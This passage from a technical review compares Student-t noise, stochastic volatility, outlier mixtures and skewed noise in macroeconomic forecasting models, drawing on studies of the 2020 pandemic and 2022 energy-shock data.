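Very few forecasts may account for the ratio of 12.8. If the two models were equally accurate in 489 of the 490 months, one forecast with an error about 280 times the Gaussian model's RMSE would produce that ratio. Either using the median of the simulated paths or setting a lower bound on ν would probably have prevented most of the excess error.

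The model with stochastic volatility and Gaussian noise had the same problem in its year-ahead forecasts, but less severely. The log of its scale follows a random walk, so some simulated paths reach enormous volatility within 12 months. The model with both stochastic volatility and Student-t noise avoided the problem, probably because it could treat the 1973 jump as an outlier and the turbulent decade as a period of high volatility, which made its estimates of each less extreme.

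The UK log marginal likelihoods, which measure fit over the whole sample, are also doubtful. A log marginal likelihood is the log of the density that a model gives to all the data, averaged over the prior. It was −4,376 for the Student-t VAR and −3,615 for the Gaussian one. But the Student-t model includes nearly Gaussian noise as a special case, and the prior gives enough probability to large ν that its log marginal likelihood should be at most about 20 lower. A deficit of 761 suggests an error in the numerical calculation. The Student-t model also has a large deficit for Canada, 346.

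### How the 2020 data changed the coefficients

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns caused output to fall far more than it ever had in the data forecasters had used to fit their models. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, examined how the pandemic data affected a euro area VAR with seven quarterly series starting in 1980, including GDP, consumer prices, the oil price and interest rates. They fitted the model to data up to the end of 2019 and then added the first three quarters of 2020 one at a time.

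The changes in the coefficients show up in how each series responds over the following quarters to an unexpected rise in GDP. With Gaussian noise, adding the second quarter of 2020 made the effect on GDP itself more persistent and weakened the effects on inflation and financial variables. Adding the third quarter left inflation with almost no response. Two or three observations had changed the relationships the model estimated from 40 years of data. With Student-t noise, the responses barely changed.

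A tighter prior, which pulls the coefficients more strongly towards simple values, also helped, but less. In a larger VAR with 23 series, the Gaussian version became explosive after the second quarter of 2020, with the effects of a shock growing without limit. A tighter prior prevented this, although the responses still changed somewhat. The Student-t version was stable under both priors.

The posterior median of ν in the smaller VAR was 4.3 before the three quarters were added, so the data already favoured heavy tails before the pandemic. Adding those quarters lowered the median to 3.3. If σ stays the same, this change raises the standard deviation of the noise by about 17%, so the forecast distribution changed even though the coefficients were stable.

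The log marginal likelihoods give the same picture. A higher value, meaning one closer to zero, is better:

| Last quarter in the data | Gaussian | Student-t | Advantage of Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Q4 | −1,348.3 | −1,267.9 | 80.4 |
| 2020 Q1 | −1,392.0 | −1,289.8 | 102.1 |
| 2020 Q2 | −1,499.8 | −1,322.1 | 177.7 |
| 2020 Q3 | −1,539.9 | −1,350.6 | 189.3 |

With a fixed prior, the change from one row to the next is the joint log score of all seven series for the new quarter. The second quarter of 2020 added about 75 to the Student-t model's advantage, almost as much as the previous 40 years had. But that advantage was already an overwhelming 80 at the end of 2019, so the case for Student-t noise in the euro area does not depend on the pandemic.

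In US data, the Student-t model's advantage in fit over the Gaussian depends heavily on the pandemic. In *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, Hartwig (2022) fitted Bayesian VARs to six quarterly series starting in late 1988. With a prior designed to resist outliers, the Student-t VAR's log marginal likelihood was 11 higher than the Gaussian VAR's at the end of 2019 and 228 higher in early 2022, so more than 95% of the later advantage came from the nine quarters in between. A model with common stochastic volatility fitted better than the Student-t model on both dates.

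Hartwig also found that the pandemic can distort a VAR through its prior. The Minnesota prior, a common choice for VARs, pulls coefficients towards simple values. Forecasters usually set its strength for each series from the standard deviation of that series' residuals. In the US data, the 2020 observations made this standard deviation 6.5 times larger for employment. This made the prior variance of the employment coefficients about 42 times smaller, which forced the coefficients almost to zero.

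Student-t noise does not protect against this, because the forecaster sets the prior before fitting the model. Scaling the prior with a measure based on medians instead of the standard deviation raised the Student-t VAR's log marginal likelihood by 133. Anyone who fits a Student-t VAR to data that include 2020 should therefore check how the prior was scaled.

### Why Phillips curves still changed

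A Phillips curve is a single equation that predicts inflation from past inflation and spare capacity in the economy, often with measures of expected inflation and import prices. Bobeica and Hartwig found that adding the 2020 data reduced the estimated effect of spare capacity by about 40% to 50%, and that switching to Student-t noise did not prevent this.

A Student-t model reduces the weight of an observation only when its residual is large. Euro area inflation was fairly calm in 2020, so the residuals of the inflation equation were ordinary and the 2020 quarters kept nearly full weight. The extreme values were in the measures of spare capacity, which are explanatory variables. Because output had collapsed while inflation barely moved, these quarters strongly pulled the estimated effect of spare capacity on inflation towards zero.

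The VAR did better because all its series share one variance multiplier each quarter. If ν = 4.3 and a quarter has a GDP residual of 15 scale units and residuals of 1 in the other six series, the earlier formula for a shared multiplier gives that quarter a weight of 0.05 in every equation, including the one for inflation. The same quarter would have a weight of 1 in a separate inflation equation with a residual of 1. The shared multiplier therefore reduces the quarter's influence on the inflation equation even though only the GDP residual is large.

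Bobeica and Hartwig confirmed this explanation with a simplified model of inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy could normally produce. The table gives the estimated effect of the output gap on inflation:

| Model | Data to 2019 Q4 | Data to 2020 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single equation, Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Single equation, Student-t noise | 0.089 | 0.059 |
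| VAR, Student-t noise with a shared multiplier | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Single equation, weights from the output gap's residuals | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Single equation, weights from inflation's residuals | 0.091 | 0.059 |

The single equation becomes stable when its weights come from the output gap's residuals, so a VAR is not automatically safer. If each series had its own multiplier, as in the model of Chiu and colleagues, the inflation equation would have kept nearly full weight on the 2020 quarters and probably changed in the same way.

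The protection also depends on timing. The collapse in the second quarter of 2020 became an explanatory variable in the third, but the rebound in output produced another huge residual, so that quarter also received a low weight. In a VAR with several lags, the collapse remains an explanatory variable in later quarters, when the residuals may be ordinary and the weights close to normal again.

### From stable coefficients to better forecasts

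A model with stable coefficients can still forecast inaccurately. In their 2021 paper, Bobeica and Hartwig had too few outcomes to measure accuracy, so they checked whether adding the 2020 data to the estimation changed the forecasts from late 2020 onwards. It visibly changed the forecasts of the smaller Gaussian VAR but not those of the Student-t VAR. The Student-t VAR's forecast was for inflation to return to just below 2%, but two years later inflation was above 11% in Germany, Austria and Italy.

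More outcomes were available by the time Bobeica and Hartwig (2023) released the published version of *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling*. They report that the Student-t VAR forecast euro area inflation better than the Gaussian one when both used only their own data, but that the sizeable gains came from adding outside information, such as the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Professional forecasters use judgement and can account for a lockdown or a supply shortage before it appears in a VAR's data.

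Forecasters can add such information by reweighting the simulated forecasts so that their average matches the survey, while changing the distribution as little as possible. They can also fix the future path of some variables, such as the oil price, and forecast inflation given that path. When Bobeica and Hartwig conditioned their forecasts on outside information, the Student-t VAR kept only part of its advantage over the Gaussian VAR. This makes sense because outside information corrects some of the same implausible paths that distorted coefficients produce. A forecaster with a good survey therefore has less to gain from changing the noise distribution.

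Hartwig found that, for US data, the choice among outlier-robust noise models mattered little for forecast accuracy, especially in a VAR with 20 series. Although the Student-t and Gaussian models differed greatly in fit, the robust models had no clear ranking, and no model was best for all variables, horizons and priors.

Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts*, report much larger gains for the US price level. Their model's mean squared error was 53% lower than a Gaussian VAR's one year ahead and 96% lower three years ahead. But their model combines heavy tails with skewness and stochastic volatility, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Student-t noise. The 96% reduction also suggests that the Gaussian VAR performed unusually badly at long horizons. Their model's advantage was largest around the financial crisis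 of 2007–09 and the pandemic, and in some other periods the two models were about equally accurate.

### Inflation after the energy shock

European inflation rose sharply from mid-2021 and again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then fell quickly in 2023. In *Inflation forecasting in turbulent times*, Ertl, Fortin and colleagues (2024) tested models on this period in six countries that relied heavily on Russian gas: Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Italy and Slovakia. Their data start in 2004. From July 2021 to February 2024, they refitted the models each month and forecast inflation one to six months ahead.

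Their main model is a monthly VAR with inflation, industrial production, GDP, and gas and oil prices. GDP comes out only quarterly, so the fitting method also simulates the missing monthly values. One version has Student-t noise and the other has stochastic volatility. The researchers compared both versions with VARs that leave out GDP and with several models that use only past inflation.

The rankings by log score and by point accuracy were quite different:

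| Type of model | Log score | Point accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five series, with GDP | Best in all six countries | Among the best in four countries |
| Four series, without GDP | Second | Usually the worst |
| Inflation only | Worst | Often among the best, and the best in Germany |

The four-series models had fairly good log scores even though their point forecasts were often poor. Ertl and colleagues think that large swings in industrial production made the inflation forecasts erratic, and that including GDP corrected this. The inflation-only model with Student-t noise had the worst log score, so the choice of variables mattered more here than heavy tails.

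Student-t noise and stochastic volatility both performed well in the VAR with GDP, and neither was clearly better. None of the VARs compared had Gaussian noise with a constant scale, so the results do not measure the gain from replacing it. However, the researchers mention that Gaussian VARs fitted to the full data could give explosive inflation forecasts, which agrees with the pandemic evidence.

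Neither Gaussian nor Student-t noise prevented long runs of errors in the same direction. Most models underestimated inflation more often than they overestimated it. In a forecast from June 2023, the 90% intervals from the VAR with stochastic volatility missed every outcome for Finland and Italy up to February 2024.

The test includes 177 forecasts for each of six countries, or 1,062 in all, but the forecasts overlap and the same energy shock affected every country. They therefore cover one episode in detail, and a different kind of shock could easily change the ranking.

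## When large errors cluster, lean to one side or are too large for Student-t

A model with independent Student-t noise assumes that large errors come at unpredictable times, that one power law describes their sizes, and that they are as likely to be positive as negative. Economic series often break these assumptions. Large errors can cluster in a turbulent decade, one error can be far larger than any before it, and nearly all the outliers can have the same sign. The residuals usually show which problem a series has, and other noise models handle each problem better.

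### Stochastic volatility

A stochastic volatility model lets the scale of the noise drift from month to month:

y_t = m_t + exp(h_t/2)·ε_t

h_t = h_{t−1} + u_t, with u_t ~ N(0, φ²)

Here ε_t is standard normal and h_t is the log of the noise variance. Because h_t follows a random walk, the best forecast of next year's log variance is this month's value. Hartwig uses h_t = ρh_{t−1} + u_t with ρ between −1 and 1, so that volatility returns to a normal level. Every series in Hartwig's VAR shares the same h_t. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses the random walk and gives each of 16 monthly US series its own h_t.

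Adding the variance multiplier λ_t from the scale mixture gives the model both changing volatility and heavy tails:

y_t = m_t + exp(h_t/2)·√λ_t·ε_t, with λ_t ~ IG(ν/2, ν/2)

Carriero and colleagues take this combination from a 2004 paper by Jacquier, Polson and Rossi. The two terms differ only in persistence, because the model draws a new λ_t every month, while h_t carries over from one month to the next.

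### Why changing volatility looks like heavy tails

Suppose a series has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in its first decade and 3 in its second. The noise has light tails in every month, but pooled over both decades it has a variance of 5 and a kurtosis of 4.9, close to that of a Student-t with ν = 7. A constant-scale model can only fit this pooled distribution with heavy tails.

A forecaster who checks only overall coverage would miss that the resulting intervals are too wide in the calm decade and too narrow in the turbulent one. An 80% interval from a Student-t with ν = 7 and a variance of 5 covers 81% of outcomes over the two decades, but 99% in the calm decade and 63% in the turbulent one.

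Clustering of large errors shows up as correlation between the absolute residuals of different months. In this example, the correlation is about 0.26 for neighbouring months and nearly as high for months a year apart. Independent noise of any shape gives a correlation of zero, with a standard error of about 0.065 for 240 months. Squared residuals are less useful because the largest few dominate the calculation, and here their correlation is only 0.16. A scale that rises with the level of the series can produce a similar pattern, and in the M3 data, allowing for that mattered far more than allowing for heavy tails.

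Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald (2012), in *Rare Shocks, Great Recessions*, show the confusion in real data. They fitted a model of the US economy to quarterly data from late 1964 to early 2011. In the model, several kinds of shock, such as changes in productivity or monetary policy, drive output, inflation and interest rates, and each kind has its own ν.

With constant volatility, the monetary policy shocks seemed to have extremely heavy tails, with a 95% posterior probability that ν was below 4. When volatility could change, the posterior mean of ν rose above 15. Large policy shocks had clustered in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so a changing scale explained them better. ν stayed low for shocks to productivity, investment and wages in both versions of the model, so those shocks do seem to have heavy tails.

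The reverse mistake is also possible. In a model with changing volatility and Gaussian noise, one large shock can be estimated as a lasting rise in volatility. With Gaussian noise, Cúrdia and colleagues estimated that US output growth was 2.5 times as volatile in 1981 as in 1994, but the estimate fell to 1.7 times with Student-t noise. Student-t noise also weakened the evidence that volatility had risen permanently after the 2008 recession.

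It is less clear which feature matters more if a forecaster can have only one. In the 2012 draft by Cúrdia and colleagues, Student-t noise alone raised the log marginal likelihood by 150 and changing volatility alone by 67. Hartwig found the opposite order in a US VAR with six series, and cites the published version of the Cúrdia study as agreeing. The table shows how far each of Hartwig's models exceeded the Gaussian VAR in log marginal likelihood, using the outlier-resistant prior:

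| Data up to | Student-t | Changing volatility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 11 | 43 | 45 |
| Early 2022 | 228 | 248 | 257 |

Heavy tails added only 2 to a model that already had changing volatility when the data ended before the pandemic, and only 8 when the data included it. A gain of 8 is strong evidence by the usual standards, but it is tiny next to the gain from dropping Gaussian noise with constant variance.

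### After a single large shock

The case for adding heavy tails to a volatility model is stronger if we look at its forecasts after a shock. Suppose that, before this month's observation, the log variance h has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The observation then turns out to be r scale units from the prediction. With Gaussian noise, its pull on h is

(r²e^{−h} − 1)/2

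This grows with the square of the error. With Student-t noise, writing q for r²e^{−h}, the pull is

((ν + 1)/2)·q/(ν + q) − 1/2

which can never exceed ν/2, however large the error. The table gives the factor by which the most probable scale rises after one observation:

| Size of error, r | Gaussian noise | Student-t noise, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| 15 | 3.33 | 1.27 |
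| 30 | 5.61 | 1.28 |

After an error of 15 scale units, the Gaussian version more than triples the width of next month's interval, while the Student-t version widens it by about a quarter. If h follows a random walk, the Gaussian version's later intervals also stay wide until enough calm months have brought the estimate of h down. The Student-t version's smaller adjustment is a disadvantage when the shock is the start of a turbulent period, because the model then needs several large errors before its intervals are wide enough.

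US payrolls followed this pattern in 2020. Employment fell by about 15% in April, nearly 16 times the previous record fall. Carriero and colleagues measure volatility as the standard deviation of the noise in annualised monthly growth. At the start of the year, all their models put it below 10 percentage points. In the model with changing volatility and Gaussian noise, the estimate rose to nearly 60 in April and was still around 20 in September, and at each date the model projected that level into the future. Their preferred model, which also allows for outliers, put April's volatility at about 90 but treated most of it as a one-off event, and the lasting component of its estimate peaked at about 12.

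Both models gave similar point forecasts. For May they predicted annualised payroll growth of −17.8% and −20.1%, while a VAR with constant Gaussian noise predicted −136%. But the volatility model's intervals were typically even wider than those of the constant-scale VAR in the spring of 2020.

Hartwig's quarterly models gave equally different estimates of volatility during the pandemic. With Gaussian noise, estimated volatility rose sharply in the second quarter of 2020 and stayed high for a long time. With Student-t noise added, the model treated 2020 as a rare event. Its volatility series was almost flat through the whole pandemic, and the posterior for ν moved from around 10 to around 3.5.

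The number of series also affects the width of the intervals. Hartwig's six-series VAR with changing volatility gave extremely wide intervals for 2021, but the 20-series version did not. All the series share one volatility, and many of the additional ones soon returned to normal, which lowered the volatility estimate. In the six-series VAR, all three alternatives to constant Gaussian noise reduced the RMSE of one-quarter-ahead GDP forecasts by 36% to 39%, although the comparison covers only nine quarters.

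### A separate distribution for very large shocks

Student-t noise has a single parameter, ν, for both moderate and enormous errors. If a series has few moderate outliers but an occasional gigantic one, no value of ν fits well. Stock and Watson proposed an alternative in 2016 for a model of inflation. It multiplies the scale of the noise by a random factor o_t that is usually 1:

y_t = m_t + exp(h_t/2)·o_t·ε_t

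o_t = 1 with probability 1 − p, and o_t ~ U(2, 10) with probability p

Carriero and colleagues raise the upper limit to 20. Each series has its own p, with a beta prior centred on one outlier every four years and given the weight of ten years of data. The Gibbs sampler needs only two more steps, to draw o_t and p.

The next table compares how often each model multiplies the scale by a large factor. For Student-t noise, the factor is √λ_t. For the mixture, p is its prior mean, 1/48.

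| Scale multiplied by more than | Student-t, ν = 3 | Student-t, ν = 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.30% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.02% | 1.2% |

A tenfold increase occurs about once in seven years under the mixture, once in 60 years under Student-t noise with ν = 3, and once in 420 years with ν = 4. To make such events more common in a Student-t model, the forecaster has to lower ν, which also produces many more moderate outliers. With the mixture, the forecaster sets the frequency of large outliers directly and can explain the prior as a number of events per decade.

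The mixture's upper limit is a weakness because, beyond a few times 20 scale units, its tail falls as fast as a Gaussian one. An error of 100 scale units is thousands of times more probable under Student-t noise with ν = 3 than under the mixture.

### Forecast results for the mixture

An earlier version of the study, with the same title (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2021), compares the mixture directly with Student-t noise. All the models in the table except the last have changing volatility. The figures are total one-month-ahead log scores for the 16 series jointly, relative to the model with changing volatility and Gaussian noise. Higher scores are better.

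| Period | Student-t | Mixture | Both | Constant Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 10 | 33 | 8 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −52 | −10 | −42 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 14 | 30 | 22 | −236 |
| March 2020 – February 2021 | 193 | 233 | 225 | −8,167 |
| All, 1975 – February 2021 | 195 | 335 | 244 | −9,200 |

The mixture beat Student-t noise in every period. Student-t noise had a total advantage of 195 over Gaussian noise with changing volatility, but 193 of that came from the pandemic year. Over the other 45 years its advantage was about 2, compared with 102 for the mixture. In the calm period from 1985 to 2007, both did worse than Gaussian noise with changing volatility, and Student-t noise did worse than the mixture.

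The comparison is slightly unfair to Student-t noise, because the prior allowed only whole-number values of ν from 3 to 40. For eight of the 16 series, including payrolls, industrial production and share prices, the posterior for ν was concentrated at 3. A lower bound of about 2.5 might have improved the Student-t scores, especially in 2020.

At longer horizons the ranking reverses. In 24-month-ahead forecasts made between 1975 and 2017, Carriero and colleagues found that the mixture alone had a CRPS 10% to 12% worse than the combined model's for consumption, industrial production and payrolls, while Student-t noise alone was 1% to 2% better. Point accuracy was nearly identical for all three models. Carriero and colleagues prefer the combined model because of these long-horizon results, and attribute the conflict to the log score's greater sensitivity to the tails. Another likely reason is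 that the mixture cannot describe moderate outliers, so these raise its volatility estimates instead. The share price estimates fit this explanation, because lasting volatility varied more under the mixture than under Student-t noise.

Two years ahead, all these models did badly against the VAR with constant Gaussian noise, which had a better 24-month CRPS than the combined model for 12 of the 16 series. For payrolls, the constant-noise VAR's CRPS was 27% lower than the basic volatility model's, while the combined model's was 9% lower. As in the UK forecasts by Chiu and colleagues, the random walk in log volatility is probably part of the cause. Carriero and colleagues also tried volatility that returns to a normal level, and report qualitatively similar results. A constant-scale model is therefore worth including in comparisons at long horizons.

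They also tested a simpler approach, which treats an observation as missing if it is more than five times the interquartile range from the series median. For Gaussian data, that is 6.7 standard deviations. In an autoregression, this method replaces the outlier in the data from which the forecast starts, which no change in the noise distribution can do. In conference slides from June 2021, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that it gave somewhat better point forecasts than the other volatility models up to six months ahead during the pandemic. But the method makes no allowance for future outliers. Its total log score was 783 below that of the basic volatility model, and nearly all of that difference came from the pandemic year.

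Finally, they tried giving all 16 series the same outlier factor each month. With this model, they found almost no outliers before March 2020, because earlier ones had affected only one or two series at a time. Its forecasts were also slightly worse in some cases. In the euro area VAR, however, a shared multiplier was useful in 2020.

### French GDP before and during the pandemic

Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, tests Student-t noise, the mixture and a hybrid that multiplies their two factors together. Nowcasting here means estimating the current quarter's GDP growth before the official figure appears. All three versions use a dynamic factor model with changing volatility, which explains 27 French series by a small number of common movements. The results come from conference slides, which leave out some definitions.

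Hong first simulated data from each fitted model and counted the outliers. The table gives the average count per monthly series. Outlier sizes appear to be in multiples of the interquartile range.

| Size of outlier | Student-t | Mixture | Hybrid | Actual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 10.5 | 0.96 | 8.67 | 14.2 |
| Above 5 | 0.04 | 2.79 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Student-t noise produced a reasonable number of moderate outliers but almost no large ones. By these counts its outliers are too rare in both ranges, although Hong describes them as too frequent. The mixture produced more than four times as many large outliers as the data contain. The hybrid came closest to the data for large outliers but was slightly less close than Student-t noise for moderate ones.

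The next table shows forecast errors relative to a basic factor model with constant Gaussian noise, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Model | RMSE before | RMSE during | RMSE after | CRPS before | CRPS during | CRPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility alone | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| With Student-t | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| With mixture | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
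| Hybrid | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.09 |

Before the pandemic, neither kind of outlier noise improved on time-varying volatility alone, and Student-t noise made the point forecasts about 4% worse. During the pandemic, Student-t noise improved the CRPS by 18% compared with time-varying volatility alone but did not help the point forecasts. Only the hybrid improved both by a wide margin. After the pandemic, every other model did worse than the basic one.

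Before the pandemic, Student-t noise improved the extreme quantiles of nowcasts made at the end of the quarter, while the average CRPS hardly changed. Relative to the basic model, the score for the 5% quantile was 0.451 with Student-t noise and 0.550 with volatility alone, an 18% improvement. For the 95% quantile, the scores were 0.655 and 0.879, a 25% improvement. But the test covers only 59 quarters, so about three outcomes would fall below a correct 5% quantile.

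The pandemic results are also fragile, because a few quarters with enormous errors determine the relative RMSEs. The ranking of the models also changes with the month of the forecast. Over the whole test period, the Student-t model's relative RMSE was 0.48 for nowcasts made two months before the end of the quarter, 1.73 one month before, and 0.56 at the end.

Hong also measured how much the first wave of the pandemic changed the models' estimates of volatility in earlier years. For GDP, the typical change was 9% with the hybrid, 12% with Student-t noise, 47% with volatility alone and 75% with the mixture. For construction output, however, Student-t noise gave the most stable estimate.

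### Outliers on one side

In the earlier example with occasional shocks, 5% of months have noise with a standard deviation of 5. Now suppose that the noise in those months has the same size as before but is always negative. A Student-t with ν = 3 and σ = 0.95 still describes the sizes reasonably well, but it has to divide the large errors equally between the two tails:

| Error | Actual frequency | Student-t probability |
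|---|---|---|
| Below −4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Above +4 | 0.003% | 1.2% |

The lower tail is too light by almost half, and the upper tail allows for large positive errors that almost never happen. The 99% interval still misses 1.3% of outcomes, as in the symmetric case, but all the misses are at the lower end. Lowering ν would not fix this, because it adds equal probability to both tails.

The two models also estimate different centres, as they did with the earlier lognormal data. A Gaussian model will estimate the mean of this noise, −0.20, given enough data, while the Student-t model estimates its location at about −0.05.

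To check for asymmetry, a forecaster can count the signs of the largest residuals. If the noise is symmetric, six independent outliers all have the same sign only 3% of the time, and five do 6% of the time. The usual skewness coefficient is less reliable because it cubes the residuals, and its sampling variance is infinite when ν is 6 or less.

One way to skew Student-t noise is to let the variance multiplier shift the centre as well:

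e_t = σ·[γ·(λ_t − ν/(ν − 2)) + √λ_t·ε_t]

When γ is negative, months with a large λ_t have both a higher variance and a lower centre, so the extreme errors are mostly negative. Subtracting ν/(ν − 2), the mean of λ_t, keeps the mean of the noise at zero. Given the λ_t, γ is an ordinary regression coefficient, so the Gibbs sampler needs little change, although the conditional distribution of λ_t is no longer inverse gamma.

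This noise needs a different prior for ν. Errors in the long tail scale with λ_t instead of its square root, so the tail density falls as |e|^(−ν/2−1) and the variance is finite only for ν above 4. A prior that works well for symmetric Student-t noise could therefore make the forecasts far too wide.

Noise in economic data may be skewed. Cúrdia and colleagues found that most of the large shocks in their model occurred during recessions, and they list the lack of skewness among its limitations. The skewed VAR by Mnasri and colleagues forecast the US price level well, but its results do not show how much skewness contributed. Hartwig's results suggest that the contribution may often be small, since even heavy tails added little to the fit once volatility could change. Smyl and colleagues found no gain from asymmetric noise.

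The direction of past outliers also does little to predict the direction of future ones. US industrial production had a large positive outlier in December 1959, when steel output recovered after a strike. Real personal income rose by about 12% in April 2020 because of government payments, while its largest fall, about 5%, came in January 2013. French GDP collapsed in the spring of 2020 and then rebounded. Over Hong's full test period, the hybrid outperformed the other models most in the upper tail, which Hong attributes to that rebound. A model that allowed only for negative shocks, based on earlier recessions, would have given the rebound very little probability.

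### Matching the noise to the residuals

Before judging the tails, it helps to model changing volatility and divide each residual by its month's estimated scale. Outliers that remain are much better evidence for heavy tails than outliers in the raw residuals.

| Pattern in the residuals | First model to try |
|---|---|
| Isolated large residuals of both signs, at irregular times | Student-t noise with a constant scale |
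| Long calm and turbulent stretches, with few outliers after rescaling | Changing volatility with Gaussian noise |
| Long stretches, with moderate outliers left after rescaling | Changing volatility with Student-t noise |
| A few enormous residuals and hardly any moderate outliers | Outlier mixture, with changing volatility if needed |
| Many moderate outliers and a few enormous ones | Student-t noise combined with the mixture |
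| Six or more large residuals, nearly all of the same sign | Skewed Student-t noise, tested against the symmetric version |
| Residuals that grow with the level of the series | A scale that depends on the predicted value |
| A long run of residuals with the same sign | A new level or trend, with the noise left as it is |
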